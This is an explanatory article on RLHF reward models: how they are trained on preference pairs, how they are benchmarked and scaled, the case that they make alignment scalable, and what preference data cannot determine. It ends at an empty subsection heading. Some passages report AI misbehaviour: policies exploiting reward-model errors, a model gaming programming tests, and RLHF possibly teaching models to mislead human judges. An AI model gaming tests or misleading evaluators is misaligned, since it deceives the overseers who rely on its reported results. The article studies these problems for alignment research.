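# Reward models as a basis for scalable alignment: what training on chosen and rejected responses leaves out

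## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to reflect how good the response is for that prompt. Developers use reward models in the later stages of training a language model, once it can already predict text well. Predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from answering a user helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Developers train the reward model on these choices, then train the language model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and later on general assistants such as ChatGPT. It has become one of the main practical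 methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

A user gives a language model a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and the model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x, written π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and in RLHF "the policy" means the language model being trained.

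### The three stages

Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers.

Labelers first wrote good responses to prompts as demonstrations. Supervised training on about 13,000 prompts then made GPT-3 more likely to produce similar responses. This fine-tuned model was the starting policy for the later stages.

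Next, to train the reward model, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The fine-tuned policy had generated most of these responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each with the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team prevented this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

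In the last stage, the policy generated responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to raise the scores. Labelers preferred the results by a wide margin, and even favoured the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters over those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

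Other teams collect their pairs differently. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a team at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two responses at every turn. For a separate dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so training did not distinguish a moderate preference from an overwhelming one. The labels don't have to come from paid annotators. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used about 15 million pairs built from the votes that users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange had cast on each other's answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik,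 Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained some of its reward models on 270,000 pairs in which the language model GPT-4o had picked the winner.

### From pairs to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the last layer outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace it with a linear layer that converts the model's internal representation of the final token into a single number, r(x, y). Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, call this design a "sequence classifier" and describe it as the most common one. The design is appealing because the reward model inherits whatever the language model already encodes about the world and about good writing. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters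 even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training larger ones could be unstable.

Labelers supply choices and not numbers, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

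Dividing the top and bottom by exp r(x, y₁) turns this into σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. Training looks for parameters that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

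loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response names Canberra and the rejected one names Sydney. The reward model gives them scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the Canberra answer is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

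A pair's effect on training depends on the slope of the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The size of this derivative equals the probability the reward model assigns to the rejected response being preferred.

| Reward gap | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Size of the gradient |
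|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, with a gap of −1.5, pushes about four and a half times as hard as a pair that it ranks correctly, with a gap of 1.5. The push is almost zero at a gap of 5, though it never reaches zero.

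If the model fits well, people should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 82% of pairs whose scores differ by 1.5. Bai and colleagues tested such predictions on held-out comparisons. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the predicted rates very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The match was worse among high-scoring responses, which matters because optimisation moves the policy towards those responses.

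### Choosing the best response, or training the policy

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but takes more computation, because each answer requires N generations and N scorings. Bai and colleagues usually set N to 16 when they collected data this way. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling.

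Reinforcement learning instead builds the preference for high scores into the policy itself. PPO is one algorithm for this. Another, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures each score against the group's average, so that responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. In either case the goal is usually to maximise the average of the score minus a penalty:

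r(x, y) − λ · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A response that has become four times as likely as it was at the start contributes log 4, about 1.4, and with λ at 0.05 it loses about 0.07 from its score.

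The penalty helps preserve what the model learned earlier. It also limits how far the policy is optimized for the score, which can keep rising after the answers have stopped getting better. Teams weight the penalty very differently. Malik and colleagues set λ to 0.05 in their main experiments. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, which with typical divergences below 100 took less than 0.1 off the score, and they suspected that they could have done without the penalty altogether.

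### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

A scalar reward model has its last layer replaced so that it outputs a number directly. A generative reward model keeps its original last layer and writes a judgment in text, for instance by naming the best of four responses or rating each one. Any capable chat model can do this with a suitable prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the resulting policy also serves as an implicit reward model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the implicit reward for response y to prompt x as β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the policy before preference training, and β is a constant. A response scores highly if preference training made it more probable. Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only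 on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

### What a benchmark score means

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. When the pairs come from ordinary labelers, disagreement among them limits how high accuracy can go. In the InstructGPT project, two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so 70% accuracy is close to the maximum on data like this. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers held out from training with 69.6%.

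RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, avoids the problem by using curated pairs. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning, and each comes with two responses, one better than the other for a reason a person can verify. The rejected response may be a program with a bug or a polished answer to a slightly different question. A good reward model should choose the better response in every pair. The best open model in the original paper scored 89.0% overall but only 76.8% on the harder chat questions.

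Its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2, compares one correct response with three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Most of its prompts come from unpublished user conversations. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The top model in the paper averaged 84.1% overall and 66.3% on prompts with an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. One part of the benchmark tests the size of score differences as well as their order. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a reward model does well only if the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

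How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts performance depends on how the model is used. When Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models, the benchmark average correlated strongly (0.87) with performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The link was weak when they trained one policy with PPO against 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about the same. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already reported that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

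Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for it, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is very slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. To test this, they treated a strong existing reward model's scores as the true quality of a response, called the gold reward. They then trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters using a copy of that model that kept its rankings but squeezed the scores together. The gold reward rose more slowly than it did with far less accurate reward models. This holds for short training runs.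 Over longer ones, an inaccurate reward model is more likely to send the policy in the wrong direction.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on whose responses it is tested on. A benchmark contains responses from a fixed collection of models, but during training the reward model has to score whatever the current policy generates. In the same experiments, one reward model trained entirely on responses from other models correctly ranked 76% of pairs of responses from other models, but only 59% of pairs from the policy itself. In the PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2*, results also dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had been built on different base models, or when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own base model instead of downloading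 the top-ranked model.

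## The argument that reward models make alignment scalable

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, made the fullest early case for reward models as a long-term route to alignment. It addressed how to create agents that behave as their users intend, where an agent is any system that acts towards a goal, from a program that plays Atari games to an assistant that runs a business. Games come with a score, but most useful work doesn't, and users can't easily write one down because they understand their own goals only implicitly. The paper proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback, as RLHF does with preference pairs, though it also allowed for other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations. The reward model represents what the user wants, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to achieve it.

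### What the separation gains

Reinforcement learning needs too many trials for people to judge them all, but a trained reward model can judge them instead. In 2018, an agent could need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game. Users also only have to judge outcomes. Someone watching a game of Go can see who won without knowing which moves decided it, and the learning algorithm has to identify those moves. An agent that copies demonstrations seldom gets far beyond the person who gave them, but one that learns from rewards can find methods its user would never have thought of. Developers can also examine the reward model separately from the policy, and can use it with a more capable agent when one becomes available.

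One of the proposal's two assumptions is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argued that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning had already picked up fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. They also gave a short proof that a correct reward function exists in principle. If at least one possible course of action counts as aligned, a function that rewards only aligned courses of action makes aligned behaviour optimal. The proof doesn't guarantee that a neural network can learn such a function from a practical amount of data.

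The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In computer science, for example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be no easier than working it out. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce.

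"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" sought a method that would keep working for agents with superhuman performance in many domains, and treated anything less as a stopgap. Unaided people can't judge some of what such agents might produce, such as machine code or a change to an ecosystem. For these cases the paper proposed recursive reward modelling. Developers first train an agent A₁ on a task that people can judge. A₁ then helps people judge the work of a more capable agent A₂, which helps them judge A₃, and so on. For example, someone training an agent to write fantasy novels could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each assistant has a narrower job than writing a novel, and people can judge its work directly. The scheme works only if evaluation stays easier than production at every step and mistakes don't build up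 from one agent to the next. The paper left open whether these conditions would hold.

Leike and colleagues wrote that success was not guaranteed and that readers should not take the proposal for a plan that achieves alignment once someone carries it out. They said the greatest weakness of the approach might be the agent's ability to exploit errors in the reward model. Early models with heavy reinforcement learning did show worrying behaviour, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of gaming programming tests, but in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike wrote that the problem increasingly looked solvable.

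### Two meanings of "scalable"

"Scalable" can mean that a small number of human judgments guide a much larger amount of training. It can also mean that supervision keeps working once a model is better at the task than the people judging its work. A method can have either property without the other.

Training a reward model on preference pairs lets a limited set of human judgments guide a much larger amount of training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where votes determined which story counted as better. They used this judge to label the training data for smaller judges, which then supervised 16 main training runs of about 90,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the policy wrote two stories and a judge picked the better one. The votes on 21,000 pairs were thus the basis for about 1.4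 million further comparisons, and more runs would have required no more votes.

A survey of training methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), calls reward modelling "human-grounded evaluation" because it turns people's judgments into a reusable evaluator. The survey contrasts it with supervision that needs human input for each task. Maths problems with an answer key belong in the second category even if a computer does the marking, because each new problem needs its own answer.

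Pairs are less obviously useful for supervising a model that outperforms its judges. A reward model learns what labelers prefer, including any mistakes that most of them make. It can still do better than a typical labeler, because training on many people's choices averages out their individual mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their best model chose the better response 86% of the time, while another group had reported a mean human score of 75%. But in the three cases where the model was confidently wrong, it scored a polished, misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. The team presented its methods as suitable for the models of the time and took seriously the concern that they might not work for much more capable ones.

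### The argument in five premises

Applied to preference pairs, the case for scalable alignment has five premises:

1. Comparing two responses is easier than producing a good one, and easier than giving a response a score.
2. Comparisons contain enough information to recover a usable reward.
3. The resulting score reflects how well a response fits its prompt.
4. The score stays right on new prompts and responses, including the responses that a policy produces after training against it.
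5. More data and larger models shrink the error that remains.

If people can't compare responses reliably, the labels will be poor. If comparisons don't determine a usable reward, even good labels can produce a misleading score. A score that ignores the prompt would teach the policy to write generically pleasing text, and one that fails on new responses would steer training wrongly in the cases that no person has checked. Premise 5 would make these problems temporary, but it works only for errors that more data can correct. Collecting more labels with the same bias would not remove it.

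### Whether comparing is easier

There is good evidence that comparing is easier than scoring. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argued, for conversations with chatbots, that a person giving scores must apply the same standard to every item, while a person making a comparison has to consider only two. Experts in that project who compared pairs of conversations agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

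People can use the same rating scale very differently. When annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5 for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another 81%. The annotators agreed more when they made comparisons than when they gave scores. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons, and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores.

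*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested ratings and comparisons on computer-generated gestures that accompany speech. Reliability was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, and participants finished each page about six seconds faster when comparing. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons faster and more consistent, in a test with only eight participants. These experiments don't establish whether the same is true for long written answers, where a comparison means reading two texts instead of one.

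People also often disagree when they compare text. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of pairs. Experts agreed somewhat more often in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement beyond chance was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35) or daily life (0.37). The project treated 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. That limit makes sense for predicting one expert's choice, but a model could score higher against the majority vote of three experts, which is less noisy.

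Disagreement doesn't have to ruin the reward model, because the Bradley–Terry loss treats each choice as partly random, and independent errors largely cancel out over many pairs. But errors that labelers share remain. Bai and colleagues had told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses with broken web links, apparently because they didn't click them. More labels from people working the same way would have taught the reward model the same mistake with greater confidence.

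Whether comparing responses is easier than writing them depends on the task. Many people who couldn't write a good short story can tell which of two stories they enjoyed more, but judging a technical answer may take much the same knowledge as writing one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers to difficult questions and programming tasks. Before the model was trained with RLHF, they misjudged 41% to 43% of its answers to the questions and 31% of its programs. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time. They judged answers one at a time rather than in pairs, but anyone who struggles to recognise a correct answer will also struggle to pick it out of two.

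The paper is better known for its claim that RLHF makes people's judgment worse. Their error rate on programs rose to 45.7% after RLHF, and on questions it rose to 58.5% with one reward model and 48.2% with another. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found major bugs that made the RLHF setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In the full review, they say they don't question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The error rates from before RLHF don't depend on the disputed training, and they are high enough to cast doubt on premise 1 for tasks like these.

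Better tools can help people judge responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then compared three ways of having people check additional training data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average rose to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when they also had a language model's notes on the task and what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines, code execution and strong language models. Most of the gain from human checking came from this assistance. This fits Leike and colleagues' idea that AI can extend what people are able to evaluate, although the judgments then depend partly on how reliable the assistants are.

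### What more data and larger models improve

Bai and colleagues measured early on how the size of a reward model and its dataset affects accuracy. They trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that accuracy on their helpfulness data roughly followed this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the size of the dataset. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the parameters adds half a point. Going from 72% to 80% with data alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons, or roughly 17 million.

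The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it has no upper limit, while disagreement among labelers limits how accurate a reward model can be. It also didn't fit every dataset. On comparisons of summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple trend fit the results. The reward models also did worse on pairs in which both responses scored highly, though average accuracy doesn't show this.

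#### WorldPM: 15 million pairs from a forum

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of scale with far more data. Before choosing StackExchange, they compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% with StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so a large part of what the model learned about good answers transferred across subjects.

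They then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the full 15 million pairs and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 outside test sets. In adversarial tests, the rejected response looks good but contains a planted error or doesn't answer the question. Objective tests cover areas such as maths, code and factual knowledge, where one response is verifiably right. Subjective tests record the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare answers from two models), the trained annotators behind the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4.

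| Test sets | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law |
| Objective (6) | No improvement on any set | Weak improvement on two sets, rising loss on some harder ones | Consistent improvement |
| Subjective (3) | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data |

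A power law means that each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same proportion. The adversarial results are encouraging, because a policy being optimised can exploit a reward model that misses hidden errors and off-topic answers. The objective results suggest that extra data helps only if the model is large enough. During the largest model's training, the loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues called this a "moment of epiphany", in which the model found a more general representation of preferences, but it happened in a single run.

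They attribute the flat subjective results to style. The chosen answer on StackExchange is more often the longer one, and length is easy to detect. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on the second group then improved slowly while accuracy on the first held steady, so the model gradually relied less on length. That should make it better at judging answers, but it can raise the loss on a test whose judges like long answers.

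To check this, the team statistically removed the effects of length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion one on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's preferences, where it was still slightly behind. More training data still brought no improvement. Removing style also made little difference on HelpSteer2, where the loss had also been flat, so style can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tests conflict with forum votes in other ways, and mention emotional and cultural preferences as factors they couldn't control for.

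The forum data was more useful as preparation for training on other pairs. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, starting from WorldPM raised its accuracy on OffsetBias, one of the adversarial tests, from 78.9% to 86.6%. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena preferences rose only from 63.3% to 64.9%. The gains were smaller when the team fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs. WorldPM also improved the policies the team trained with reinforcement learning, and their internal scores rose from 56.6 to 64.5 for code and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing.

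Programs can already check many answers in maths and coding. Developers need reward models most for qualities that no rule can define, and this is where 15 million pairs brought no steady gain. Wang and colleagues concluded that progress on subjective preferences would depend less on the amount of data than on better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences. (POLAR, which pretrains reward models without chosen and rejected labels, is one attempt at the latter.)

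#### Skywork-Reward-V2: the quality of the pairs

Liu and colleagues got much better results by being selective. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, which brought the total to about a million. Finally, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions of pairs without human help.

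In tests with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million pairs without this curation gave no improvement over the starting model, while adding more curated data kept helping. Trained on only 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of that version, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. In one round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, while human curation added 2.3 points over the starting model.

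The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model. It reached 77.3% on Chatbot Arena preferences, where no earlier open reward model in the comparison had exceeded 64.2%. WorldPM's flat curve was therefore not the limit of what a reward model can learn about subjective preferences. However, some of the improvement may come from public training pairs that resemble the test.

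Larger models also scored higher, with diminishing returns. Four Qwen3 models trained on the same pairs averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. The model that scored 85.8 also had 8 billion parameters but was built on Llama 3.1. Switching to that base model raised the average by 6.5 points, more than the Qwen3 models gained from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

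In the final filtering stage, the system kept a pair without further checks if the current reward model gave the labelled winner more than a 50% chance of being preferred. If the reward model and the original label shared a mistake, the pair went straight into the training data. The process applies a small amount of careful human judgment to millions of pairs, but it can't reliably correct errors that the human-checked examples don't cover.

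#### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Reducing a reward model's error on held-out pairs helps alignment only if it leads to better policies. Some work, such as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), skips accuracy and relates the amount of preference data directly to the reward a policy can attain. Raychev and colleagues examined the link between accuracy and policy quality in their experiments with stories. They used generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in one version that named the better story immediately and another that reasoned in writing first.

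The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size. Yet the immediate judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the large judge trained on Reddit votes. The average difference in peak quality was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. The difference was statistically clear in five of the eight. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

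Making the judge larger usually helped, even when it was already larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the peak rating was 1488 with an immediate judge of 4 billion parameters, 1549 with one of 8 billion, and 1719 with one of 14 billion.

All these ratings come from the large judge, a language model that also answers immediately and may favour policies trained by similar judges. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote the stories in those pairs. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the trained policies, it chose the story from the policies trained by immediate judges only 42 times. High ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line.

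## What a set of chosen and rejected pairs determines

Premise 2 is that comparisons contain enough information to recover a usable reward. Even unlimited, error-free labels would leave part of the score undetermined. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the pairs constrain how those answers score relative to each other, but not how high they score as a group.

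### A free constant for every prompt

Suppose a reward model r(x, y) fits the data well. Choose any function c(x) of the prompt, add it to every score, and call the result r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The gap, the predicted probability and the loss all stay the same. Zhao (2026) proves the same result in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

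In the following example, the second reward model adds 5 to every answer to the legal question and nothing to the answers about Australia.

| Prompt | Response | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra (chosen) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney (rejected) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A hard legal question | Vague answer (chosen) | −1.0 | 4.0 |
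| A hard legal question | Wrong answer (rejected) | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Both models have a gap of 1.5 on each pair, so they make the same predictions and have the same loss. More data of this kind could never favour one over the other. Yet the second model scores a wrong answer about the law above a correct answer about Australia.

The constant c(x) is harmless when a developer only compares answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N selects the same answer whatever the constant is. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, which cancels the constant. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, c(x) adds the same amount to every policy's average score, so the best policy doesn't change.

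The constant matters when someone uses the score as an absolute measure. If a developer filters training data by keeping every response that scores above 1, the first model keeps only the Canberra answer, and the second also keeps both legal answers. The same problem affects a rule that sends low-scoring answers to a human, or a search for the prompts on which a policy does worst. A trained reward model outputs some level for each prompt, and that level may be informative, but it comes from the network's starting weights and how it generalises. Measuring pairwise accuracy doesn't test whether the level is right.

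Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that best-of-N can therefore return the least bad of several unacceptable answers. They propose letting labelers reject all the answers. Rejection is treated as another option with a score of zero, so an answer's score is the log-odds of choosing it over rejection, and a positive score means the answer is good enough for that prompt. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, ordinary best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. A version that returned an answer only if it passed the acceptability threshold cut these failures by 70%. Labelers for an earlier public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could also mark both responses as invalid, but its makers dropped those pairs before training.

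### When a single score can fit the preferences

The usual assumption is that, for a given prompt, each response has a true score and labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions the true score, because if people only ever compare responses, it is unclear that a true number exists beyond their order. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar avoid the assumption by starting from the data.

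They define the conditional preference distribution, which is the probability that y is the chosen response, given that y and y′ appear together in a pair for prompt x. If P(x, y, y′) is the probability of drawing a pair with y chosen and y′ rejected, then

ω(y preferred to y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

A Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities exactly only if the odds P(x, y, y′)/P(x, y′, y) equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. Each response's factor must be the same whichever response it is compared with. For example, if people prefer A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, an exact fit requires that they prefer A to C by 8 to 1, but real preferences need not follow this rule.

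One way to guarantee it is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other, given the prompt. A developer might have a strong model write the good responses and a weak model the bad ones. Let p₊(y | x) be the probability of y among chosen responses and p₋(y | x) its probability among rejected ones. The score that fits is then

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

plus any constant for the prompt. Suppose a careful answer makes up 60% of the chosen responses to some prompt and 20% of the rejected ones, while an evasive answer makes up 10% and 40%. Their scores are log 3 = 1.10 and log 0.25 = −1.39. The gap of 2.48 corresponds to a probability of 0.92. Counting pairs gives the same result: the careful answer wins in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of all pairs and loses to the evasive one in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and 24/26 is 0.92.

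The formula shows how much the score depends on where the responses came from. If a strong model wrote the chosen responses and a weak model wrote the rejected ones, the score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response. It therefore rewards the strong model's habits of style along with its better reasoning.

The rule can also hold without independence. The model fits if one policy writes both responses and labelers then choose between them exactly according to the Bradley–Terry formula. But Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two then depend on each other.

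Many teams build pairs by sampling N responses, marking the best as chosen, and rejecting either the worst or a random other one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such pairs generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model. If the judge is perfect, the better response always wins, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two scores, and no finite gap is optimal. The size of the gap then depends on the limits of the network, not on how much better one response is.

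If the rejected response is instead an independent draw from the policy, the learned score ranks responses correctly, but the size of the gaps still depends on N. Suppose one response is better than 90% of what the policy writes and another is better than 50%. If each response is rare, the formula gives a gap of about (N − 1) log(0.9/0.5), which is 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8. The predicted probability that the first response is preferred therefore rises from 64% to 98% for the same two responses. The choice of N during data collection can thus change how strongly reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward higher-scoring responses.

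#### What training finds when no score fits

When no scores can reproduce the preferences, minimizing the expected loss gives the closest match that scores can produce, called a KL projection. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant and a scale factor, this loss is the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted probabilities of winning, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore fits the scores more to pairs that developers collect often, at the expense of rare ones.

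More data brings the model closer to this compromise but not to the preferences themselves. In a simulation with 16 possible responses, the team trained one network on preferences that a score could represent and another on preferences that no score could represent. As the number of pairs rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first network and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second.

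### Margin, connectivity and the amount of data

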